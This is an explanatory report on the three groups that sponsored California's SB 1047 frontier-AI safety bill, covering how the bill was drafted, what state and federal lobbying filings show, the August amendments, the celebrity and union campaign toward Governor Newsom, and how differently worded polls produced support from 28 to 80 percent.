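# How the sponsors of California's SB 1047 lobbied for it: the groups, their filings, their campaign and their funders

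## 2023 to February 2024: the bill and the three groups behind it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February, the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with versions of those models that someone had trained further at a cost of $10 million or more. No existing model met those thresholds, as the podcast 80,000 Hours noted in August 2024. Developers of future models that did would have had to guard against "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or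 at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them; and other harms of similar gravity.

*California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov Newsom approval* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) includes the bill's official digest. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, protect the model from theft and stop users from misusing it. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations and allowed the attorney general to sue developers. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups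 and community groups. CalCompute has little apparent connection to catastrophic risk, but it is the main reason an economic policy group was among the sponsors.

### What a sponsor does in Sacramento

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group. The member who introduces the bill, called the sponsor in Congress, is called the author in the glossary of the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyers. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, writes in California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that the sponsor brings the idea or the actual wording to a legislator. He quotes the Legislative Counsel's definition of a sponsor as whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage".

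Most of a sponsor's work falls under the second half of that definition. In the California Globe in 2023, Micheli and a co-author advised sponsors to estimate how many supporters they can find, assign roles to their staff and volunteers, and decide whether to hire lobbyists or use their own. A group that only supports a bill can do far less. At one Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, transcribed, the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Everyone else could state a name, an affiliation and a position, or send a letter.

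No rule sets how much a group must do to count as a bill's sponsor. The California Labor Federation told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that sponsoring meant working closely with the bill's author and helping to run a public campaign. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, went further: "Sponsorship means we take ownership." KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 67 percent of bills with a listed sponsor became law in the 2013–2014 session, compared with 43 percent of all bills. Some of that gap probably comes from experienced groups choosing bills that can pass, so it is a poor measure of what a sponsor adds.

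SB 1047 does not quite fit Micheli's description. Wiener published an outline of the bill, and the sponsors say he then looked for groups to help him write it.

### From the salons to SB 294

Wiener described how he became interested in AI safety in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview. People he trusted, including AI company employees and start-up founders, asked him to talk with them about the subject, and he went to a series of dinners and salons in San Francisco. The people there were enthusiastic about the technology but worried that the only protection against its dangers was a set of non-binding pledges from the companies. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund), gave 80,000 Hours a similar account. He said that people talk about AI risk at San Francisco get-togethers and that Wiener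 became "really taken with" it. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author backed the bill, someone asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and months later she heard that he had taken it to heart.

All of these accounts come from the bill's supporters. Dean Ball's hostile article for the news site Pirate Wires, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, traced the connection further back, to Wiener's long support for home building. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism (a movement that gives some priority to preventing human extinction), had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of his housing bills. Ball took this as a sign that Wiener and effective altruists had been in contact for years. The link is real but weak, because a grant to a housing group doesn't show who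 talked to Wiener about AI, and the dinners are enough to explain his interest.

The talks first produced SB 294, in September 2023. It was an intent bill, an outline that legislators publish to draw comments at a point in the year when it cannot move through the normal process. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. It would apply above some level of computing power. Developers would disclose what risks they were testing for and what they would do if they found any. A state body would review those disclosures, and developers who failed to take precautions would face liability. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. The outline also included CalCompute.

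Wiener's office said it had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and quoted its founder, Paul Christiano, praising the plan. It named none of the three groups that later became sponsors. Wiener said he would spend the autumn collecting feedback, and in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) he pointed to the early outline as proof of good faith. He later said that he had texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, but that hardly anyone answered.

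### The three sponsors

**The CAIS Action Fund** is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. CAIS was best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. US tax law limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities but not by 501(c)(4) groups, which gives a research nonprofit like CAIS a reason to open a second organisation. Ball quotes Calvin as saying that CAIS set up the Action Fund after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener", who wanted a body that could do more direct policy work.

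So Wiener, or his staff, had evidently been in touch with CAIS before the Action Fund existed. Calvin said on the podcast that the senator approached the Action Fund after the intent bill. Both statements can be true if Wiener first asked CAIS for advice and then went to the new group for help with the text.

Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the aim was to turn AI companies' existing promises, on testing and cybersecurity for example, into legal duties. The dangers he listed were the ones in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) repeated a related point that Hendrycks had made to Bloomberg, that a later president could rescind an executive order but a statute would be harder to undo. Calvin thought the bill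 was modest. It did not include licensing, strict liability (liability without proof of fault) or testing by the government itself, all of which some people in AI safety wanted.

Teenagers started **Encode**, then called Encode Justice, around 2020, with Sneha Revanur as founder and leader. By 2024 it claimed about a thousand young members across every inhabited continent, and Astral Codex Ten reported that people were already calling Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI". Its stated cause was "safe and equitable AI", which covers more than catastrophic risk. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, was its other main figure on the bill. He told Goldman that Encode tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues" and that he had not expected opponents to fight so hard. It is harder to identify what Encode wanted in the bill's text than what the other two sponsors wanted, but it clearly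 brought a constituency, which a research nonprofit lacks.

**Economic Security California Action** had almost no history in AI safety. Its wider organisation became known for guaranteed income, starting with a pilot in Stockton, and for tax credits for poor families. The group's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* also lists campaigns against corporate monopolies and for "public options", state-run alternatives to private suppliers, such as California's programme to make its own cheap medicines. A state computing cluster fits with these campaigns. Teri Olle, the group's director, said in its *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and that people with brilliant ideas could not afford the computing power to pursue them.

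Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of the national Economic Security Project Action, and many accounts of SB 1047, including Astral Codex Ten's, name the parent as the sponsor. Legislative staff named the California arm in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a bill analysis for an April hearing, and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis from June. Wiener's press office shortened the name to "Economic Security California", and a later statement on a different AI bill gave Olle's employer as "Economic Security Project California". CalMatters' database page *Economic Security Project Action* links several such variants to the national group and warns that government sources share no standard name for an organisation. Anyone who searches lobbying records under only one name can easily miss filings.

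### Who wrote the text, and where CalCompute came from

Opponents often said that CAIS wrote SB 1047. Ball said that CAIS and Hendrycks drafted it "in all but name" and called Hendrycks its intellectual driving force. Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, states as fact, without a source, that Hendrycks was the bill's "original drafter". It also quotes Daniel Jeffries, an AI entrepreneur and critic of the bill, who attributed the first draft to "non-profit groups" in the plural.

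Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener's office supplied the high-level intentions and the three sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones". He said that some legislators defer to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with each choice. Calvin had an interest in saying so, and Ball in saying the opposite, since a senator who understands his own bill makes a better advocate for it.

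Nearly everything in the September 2023 outline was also in the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the next spring: the computing threshold, the testing, the state reviewer, the liability, the customer checks and CalCompute. The spring version also included much that Wiener's office had not mentioned in September.

- It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks. It had no $100 million floor yet.
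- It required a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a dangerous capability in its model. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury.
- It required the capability for a full shutdown.
- It protected whistleblowers.
- It obliged developers and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate among customers.

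This pattern fits Calvin's account better than Ball's. The framework was Wiener's before the sponsors began work on the text, though it already owed something to AI safety researchers such as Christiano. The technical provisions came later, and CAIS, the only research organisation among the sponsors, is the most likely source of many of them. The pricing rule looks more like the work of a group that campaigns against monopolies. If CAIS did write many of the clauses, it was doing a sponsor's job as the Legislative Counsel defines it. Critics have a better complaint that too narrow a group shaped the bill. Wiener answered that complaint in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying he sent a draft to several future opponents before he introduced the bill. He said some didn't respond and some told him it looked reasonable. He declined to name them, so outsiders can't check this.

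The origin of CalCompute is disputed. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, reported that the economic security group came up with the idea and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the safety advocates' in a single bill. The dates make this doubtful. CalCompute was already in SB 294 alongside the safety rules, and Senator Scott Wiener's office credited an earlier Stanford University proposal for a National Research Cloud. Calvin said Wiener approached the economic security group after that. The group may have been talking to Wiener earlier than Calvin knew, but more probably it saw in his outline the kind of public option it already campaigned for, and backed the bill to defend and expand that option.

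Economic Security California Action treated CalCompute as the main part of the bill. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the group announced it the next day with a headline about a "public cloud" and equal access to AI. The announcement's opening paragraph mentioned the safety tests only in a subordinate clause.

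## February to August 2024: lobbying the Legislature, and what the filings show

After Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, the sponsors had until the end of August to get it through both houses. Much of the lobbying on a bill happens in conversations with legislators and their staff, and California requires people who are paid to lobby to report it. Those reports are fairly useful on the companies that lobbied on SB 1047 but nearly useless on its three sponsors.

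### What California makes lobbyists report

The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory* (2023) describes a lobbyist, "generally speaking", as someone who is paid to communicate directly with officials to influence bills or regulations. Some lobbyists work for lobbying firms, which represent many clients, and others are on the staff of the organisation they speak for. In both cases, the organisation that pays for the lobbying is a lobbyist employer and must file its own reports.

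A lobbying firm or lobbyist employer must register with the Secretary of State within 10 days of qualifying as one, according to LegalFina's *Section § 86100*, an annotated copy of the statute. It also pays $50 a year for each lobbyist it lists. The lobbyist, the firm and the employer then each file a quarterly report on who paid for lobbying, how much they paid, and which bills and agencies it concerned. Reports filed electronically appear on Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's public database.

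The filings give limited information about lobbying on any single bill. An employer reports one total for the quarter and doesn't have to divide it among bills (CalMatters, 2024). The entries list bill numbers but not the client's position on them. The total can include advertising, as Google's did that summer, but it mostly leaves out polls, press events and volunteers' time. An unpaid student who visits a legislator's office doesn't meet the definition of a lobbyist, so the filings may leave out such work by a group like Encode.

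The state has also done little to check the reports. The law calls for random audits of a quarter of lobbying firms and employers. Mondaq's *CA Bill Would Shift Lobby Filer Audits to Fair Political Practices Commission* says that the Franchise Tax Board, which was responsible for the audits, had finished four of the roughly 600 due for 2017 to 2020.

### The sponsors' missing filings

No source found outside Cal-Access shows a California lobbying registration for any of the three sponsors, under any variant of their names. Nor does any name the lobbyists or lobbying firms they used, or report payments in any quarter of 2024. Only a search of Cal-Access could settle whether such filings exist.

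The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's political ethics agency, draws employers for audit from the Secretary of State's registration data. Its pool for the 2023–2024 session held 837 employers, according to the FPPC's *Audit Selection* (2025). The agency's list for that session, *Lobbyist Employers* (2023), does not include any of the three sponsors. It also omits Amazon and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, though both certainly had lobbying to report in 2024. The likely reason is that these audits are limited to employers with at least one lobbyist of their own, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). The sponsors therefore probably had no registered lobbyist on staff, though they could still have hired an outside firm.

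They may have had nothing to register. The definition of a lobbyist depends on paid, direct communication with officials, and a sponsor's staff can spend most of their time drafting text, recruiting supporters and writing to committees. There is no record of how often Calvin, Gandhi or Olle met legislators in person. Economic Security California Action was also new. The Economic Security Project (2024) announced its California affiliate on January 30, eight days before Wiener introduced the bill.

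Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the group's lobbying spending at $490,000 for 2024 and $420,000 for 2025. The 2024 total is the one large figure in circulation for a sponsor, and it is almost certainly for lobbying in Washington, though the page doesn't specify whether the money went on federal or state work. The CAIS Action Fund has been registered to lobby Congress since September 2023, and the same page lists 15 proposals it made to congressional offices in 2024, for defence and general funding bills. The round number also fits federal reports, which give amounts to the nearest $10,000. ProPublica, which republishes those reports, warns that some groups wrongly include state lobbying in them. Some of the $490,000 could therefore have paid for work on SB 1047, but nothing shows that it did, and it would be a mistake to quote the total as the cost of the Sacramento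 campaign.

Economic Security Project Action, the national parent, also had in-house federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2024. The first issues listed in its report, as reproduced by ProPublica, are the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit. No state or federal lobbying figure has been found for Encode.

### Allies

Reports by other groups are easier to find. California Target Book's *SB 892* collects the lobbying reports that mention SB 892, a 2024 bill on standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys, and many of those reports also name SB 1047. The collection would omit a group that lobbied on SB 1047 but not on SB 892, so it is not evidence about the sponsors.

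TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that wants stricter rules for the tech industry, is the only ally whose reports are known to name the bill. Its coalition report for the third quarter of 2024 lists SB 1047 among more than 40 measures, many of them apparently unrelated to AI. The second-quarter report doesn't mention SB 1047, so the coalition either took up the bill late or was slow to report it. The entries show no amounts. A related organisation, TechEquity Action, paid the firm Yoshihara Law & Policy $24,000 in the third quarter for work on four other bills.

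The coalition's next listed report, for the first quarter of 2025, repeats the third-quarter list exactly, although Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and the session was over. Whoever filed the report had evidently copied the old list, which is a reason for caution in treating a bill number in any of these filings as evidence of lobbying.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, also backed the bill. Its director of US policy, Landon Klein, had once worked for the Assembly's privacy committee. The institute is not on the FPPC's list either, and no state filing by it has been found.

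The Senate Judiciary Committee counted labour organisations among the bill's supporters in April. Several large unions had lobbyists in Sacramento, including the California Labor Federation and the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), according to the FPPC. But no union lobbying report that names SB 1047 has been found. SEIU Local 1000's report for the second quarter lists 20 bills, including SB 892 but not SB 1047. Unions may have supported the bill by letter while their lobbyists worked on other matters.

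### What the companies reported

Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Workday and the Computer & Communications Industry Association named SB 1047 in employer reports during 2024. The payments to outside firms are more informative because each is listed with its own set of bills. The table shows the main payments listed in California Target Book.

| Client | Lobbying firm | Quarter of 2024 | Fee | Bills listed |
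|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue | First | $48,000 | 24 |
| Chamber of Progress | Leah Barros | First | $30,000 | 13 |
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | Second | $34,500 | 6 |
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | Third | $34,500 | 6 |
| IBM | Kahn, Soares & Conway | Third | $28,000 | 3 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | California Advisors | Third | $15,000 | 5 |

Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of tech companies called the Chamber of Progress publicly opposed the bill. The filings don't give a position for Amazon or IBM.

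Adding up these fees would not give the cost of fighting SB 1047, as Amazon's third-quarter payment shows. Pinnacle listed six bills for its $34,500, and an equal split would put $5,750 on SB 1047. But the filing is equally consistent with a single phone call about SB 1047 and a quarter spent on almost nothing else, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to $34,500. Pinnacle had also charged exactly $34,500 in the second quarter, when two of the six bills were different. This suggests a flat retainer, in which case Pinnacle did not charge by the bill.

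IBM's lobbying firm listed only three bills, and SB 1047 was the only one it also lobbied the governor's office about. This suggests that IBM cared about SB 1047 in particular and was already thinking about a veto.

The filings for all three third-quarter payments in the table also list AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated systems. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. AB 2930 would have affected many more businesses than SB 1047, and the firms may well have spent more time on it.

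Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, which CalMatters found was the most any organisation had spent in a quarter in a decade. Most of that went to two associations: the California Taxpayers Association got $2.75 million, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association got about $7 million. Those two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made tech companies pay for journalism. Google did spend some money fighting SB 1047, but the two payments left less than $1 million for all its other lobbying. Wiener, who had reason to present Google as a rich opponent, also thought the money was aimed mainly at a journalism bill.

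Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet reported more ordinary sums, nearly $200,000 each for state lobbying on all their bills in the first half of 2025. The industry almost certainly had more registered lobbyists on SB 1047 than the bill's supporters did. These reports don't show how much either side spent on the bill, so they can't be used to work out how much more the industry spent.

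### In committee

The sponsors started from a good position. For the April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill had support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" and was opposed by the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21.

In June the bill reached Bauer-Kahan's committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and parts of the staff analysis read like a brief for the sponsors. The staff opened with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned about their own industry. They called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow, which was also Calvin's main argument for the bill. They also corrected what they called misconceptions,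 writing that the bill would not create a licensing regime and that open-source models would not come with a kill switch that users could never remove.

That support came with conditions. The committee's amendments removed an exemption from most duties for developers who could show in advance that a model was not dangerous. They also put the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would oversee developers, under a five-member board with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Outside audits would begin in 2028. Wiener promised further work on enforcement, whistleblowers and placing CalCompute within the state's university system.

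Public testimony can't have done much to persuade legislators. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that the Assembly's judiciary committee also limited each side to two main witnesses on July 2. At most two of the three sponsors could have been main witnesses, with about four minutes between them. An analysis like the June one probably helped the sponsors more, because every committee member could read it before voting.

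By late August the balance had reversed, with declared opponents outnumbering supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis's tally. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Together, these figures imply roughly 50 supporters at most. The opponents included AI companies, venture capital firms, members of Congress and San Francisco Mayor London Breed.

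Klein said the opposition looked larger than it was among the public because venture capital firms had activated a whole network of AI companies. This explanation has some merit, since a start-up that sends one letter counts the same in this kind of tally as a trade association with hundreds of members, and an investor with a large portfolio can produce many letters quickly. But legislators look at these lists, and the sponsors had not managed to assemble a comparable one.

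### The August amendments

Wiener published a heavily amended bill on August 19, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows one more version three days later. Pluribus News attributes the changes to feedback from industry. The version that came out of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have created the Frontier Model Division, let it charge fees, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed all three provisions. Developers would instead send the attorney general a statement of compliance, without the perjury penalty, and reports of safety incidents. The amended bill kept the board, which would approve regulations written by another state agency.

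The central prohibition also became easier on developers. Before August, the bill barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In August, this wording became "will cause or materially enable". The new version would have been much harder to apply to a model that merely made some harm possible or gave an attacker trivial help.

CalCompute shrank too. The earlier text called for the state to hire consultants to create the cluster, while the August text only called for a consortium to write a framework for creating one and report by January 2026, if the Legislature funded the work. This was a loss for Economic Security California Action, which had presented the cluster as the main point of the bill.

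One change went the other way. The annual outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.

The sponsors' reasons for accepting these changes are not on record, so what follows is inference. The bill kept its main safety duties and the attorney general's power to sue. Opponents could easily attack a new regulator and a criminal penalty, and the bill could work without them because it still had audits and the attorney general. If the sponsors had to give something up to get the bill past the Assembly and Newsom, these were sensible choices. The weaker wording of the prohibition was probably the more serious concession, although it attracted less notice than the end of the Frontier Model Division.

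The amendments changed the position of Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer that the bill would have regulated. The company wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The letter fell well short of an endorsement, but it made it harder for opponents to argue that no serious developer could accept the bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta remained opposed.

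### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 48 to 16. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 by name, including at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. About 16 members did not vote, a common way in Sacramento to avoid offending either side. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. Some accounts give different counts for these votes.

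Compared with May, the bill had lost two yes votes in the Senate and gained eight noes. That is a small shift after a summer of opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. Two other contested tech bills did worse. Bauer-Kahan withdrew AB 2930 in the session's last hours, after the Senate had cut it back severely. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal gave up his bill to fine social media companies for harm to children. It had been winning unanimous votes until amendments close to Meta's recommendations changed its purpose. Lowenthal blamed the tech lobby's relationships at "very specific pain points" in the legislative process, above all the Senate's appropriations stage.

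SB 1047 got past those points with its main duties intact. Wiener's standing in the Senate may have mattered as much as anything the sponsors did, and the August concessions surely helped. But some opponents were already counting on a veto. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted one because Governor Newsom regarded the tech industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". The Legislature sent Newsom the bill on September 9.

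## August 2024 to September 2025: the public campaign, the veto and the return with SB 53

After SB 1047 passed, the sponsors had only Newsom left to persuade, who had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill. The campaign's website, safesecureai.org, carried letters from prominent supporters, replies to opponents and instructions for anyone who wanted to help.

The SB 1047 coalition asked people to tweet at Newsom, phone his office, sign a petition, send a message through his website and email him a letter. It gave them a tweet to post and a phone script, and told them which keys to press on the governor's phone menu. The script and the sample message praised Newsom's record on climate change and marriage equality and asked him to lead on AI safety as well. Neither mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or human extinction. The coalition offered no template for the letter because it thought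 letters worked best when each was different. Organisations could fill in a form to add their names to a joint letter of support.

More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September 2024, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, according to the sponsors' joint press release after the veto (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

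### Encode's reply to Congress

The campaign faced opposition within Newsom's own party. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked him to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, published a statement against the bill the next day.

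In *Setting the Record Straight*, published on the campaign site, Gandhi replied to the House members for Encode. They had said that developers would have to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that the bill did not require this and that the institute had published guidance in July. He pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's control, not open-source copies. He added that companies could not escape the bill by moving their headquarters, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. He said Encode was also working on deepfakes and that he wanted a "both/and" approach.

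Gandhi was convincing on what the bill said but less so on the science. He answered the objection that testing methods were immature by saying that the top labs had already promised the White House to do such tests. That promise shows only that the companies thought testing was possible, while the House members were worried that the tests weren't good enough to settle whether a developer had met a legal duty.

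### From AI researchers to film stars

The early public case for the bill relied on scientific authority. On August 7, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

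Elon Musk endorsed the bill on August 26. The American Prospect reported that Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety, wrote in TIME that he and Musk had discussed the bill a few days earlier. Few other endorsements have a documented link to a particular person among the sponsors.

On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement that AI companies could and should test for severe harms. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) listed xAI's head of legal and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, among the signers. The statement showed that some people who had worked at AI companies also thought the bill's duties were workable, though the signers spoke for themselves and OpenAI still opposed the bill.

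The coalition then moved well beyond AI. That same week, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) published letters from three new supporters:

- SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, with 160,000 members;
- the National Organization for Women (NOW), with about 500,000;
- Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women.

The SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation had already joined the campaign. On September 17, ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, wrote to Newsom, appealing to him "as a parent yourself". It compared AI to social media and gun violence, threats on which it said parents were always "playing catch up".

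A week later, more than 125 Hollywood figures signed an open letter, among them J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes. They reminded Newsom, "We voted for you," the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) reported. Several had helped him defeat a recall in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. By the day of the veto, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists as supporters, along with 70 academics, 100 youth leaders and several more unions.

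It is not entirely clear who recruited the actors. Dean Ball credited Encode with bringing in more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers wrote the letter (*Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*). Both accounts could be true. In their release after the veto, the sponsors offered interviews with SAG-AFTRA leaders, former OpenAI staff and professors through a single contact at CAIS, so CAIS was evidently handling at least some of the press work for the whole coalition.

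### Did the allies want the same thing?

Ball thought the new allies were a mistake. In a post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI". He warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause" if its advocates joined forces with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners. He thought it would lose technology enthusiasts who were open to some regulation.

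The comedian Adam Conover endorsed the bill in a video, where he called much of the talk of a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing". SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom described its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, which SB 1047 did not address. NOW's president told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big tech companies accountable.

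But Ball's description doesn't fit all of them. The Hollywood signers had just thanked Newsom for two bills that protected performers, and wrote that this one was "about protecting everyone". Their letter cited the lab employees' warning about biological weapons. The Verge's anonymous contact said many of them had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections. Astral Codex Ten described Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the most visible, as a long-time effective altruist.

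The blogger's own answer to Ball was mostly about tactics. He accepted that the allies had different motives but argued that coalitions don't need perfect agreement. Supporters had already weakened the bill and the tech industry had fought it anyway, so he thought Ball needed to show that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker one. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't resolve Ball's worry about the long run, since allies who joined out of distrust of tech companies might later want quite different laws.

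### What the polls measured

Both sides commissioned polls, and the share of voters in favour ranged from 28 to 80 percent, depending mostly on what people read before they answered.

The sponsors' favourite figure was the 77 percent support reported in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The CAIS Action Fund commissioned the survey, according to The American Prospect. The pollster described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, for example, its developer would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The description included no costs or arguments against the proposal. Gandhi cited the figure as support for SB 1047 itself, although the pollster's memo doesn't mention the bill.

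Economic Security Project Action used almost the same wording in September for a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which found 78 percent in support, 12 percent opposed and 10 percent unsure. A second question asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no option for the unsure. On that question, 80 percent chose "sign it" and 20 percent chose "reject it", so support was only two points higher than on the first question, while opposition was eight points higher. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the 80 percent figure in its headline.

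The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll whose wording leaned much further in the other direction, against SB 1047. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). They then read that the bill would create a state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, expose "small startup companies" to fines of tens of millions of dollars, and perhaps drive companies out of the state. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm.

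Part of the question was defensible at the time of the poll, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed a week later. The line about small start-ups was misleading, because the bill covered only models above a high cost threshold. Wiener objected to what he called a "manipulative push poll question". A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill.

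The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran its own polls. *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) put support at 59 percent in July, and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* put it at 65 percent in early August. After critics objected to these polls, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new questionnaire with Ball. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* gives the wording. Respondents read what the bill would require, then the opponents' argument that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

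| Commissioned by | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Safety case only | 77% | Not given |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Economic case against only | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Safety case only | 78% | 12% |
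| AIPI, with Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both cases | 62% | 25% |

These polls had different samples, so wording may not explain all of the difference in their results. But the last two took place within days of each other, and support was 16 points lower and opposition twice as high in the one that gave arguments for and against the bill. Support was 28 percent in the poll that left out the safety case. Most respondents probably had no settled view of the bill and were judging the description they were given.

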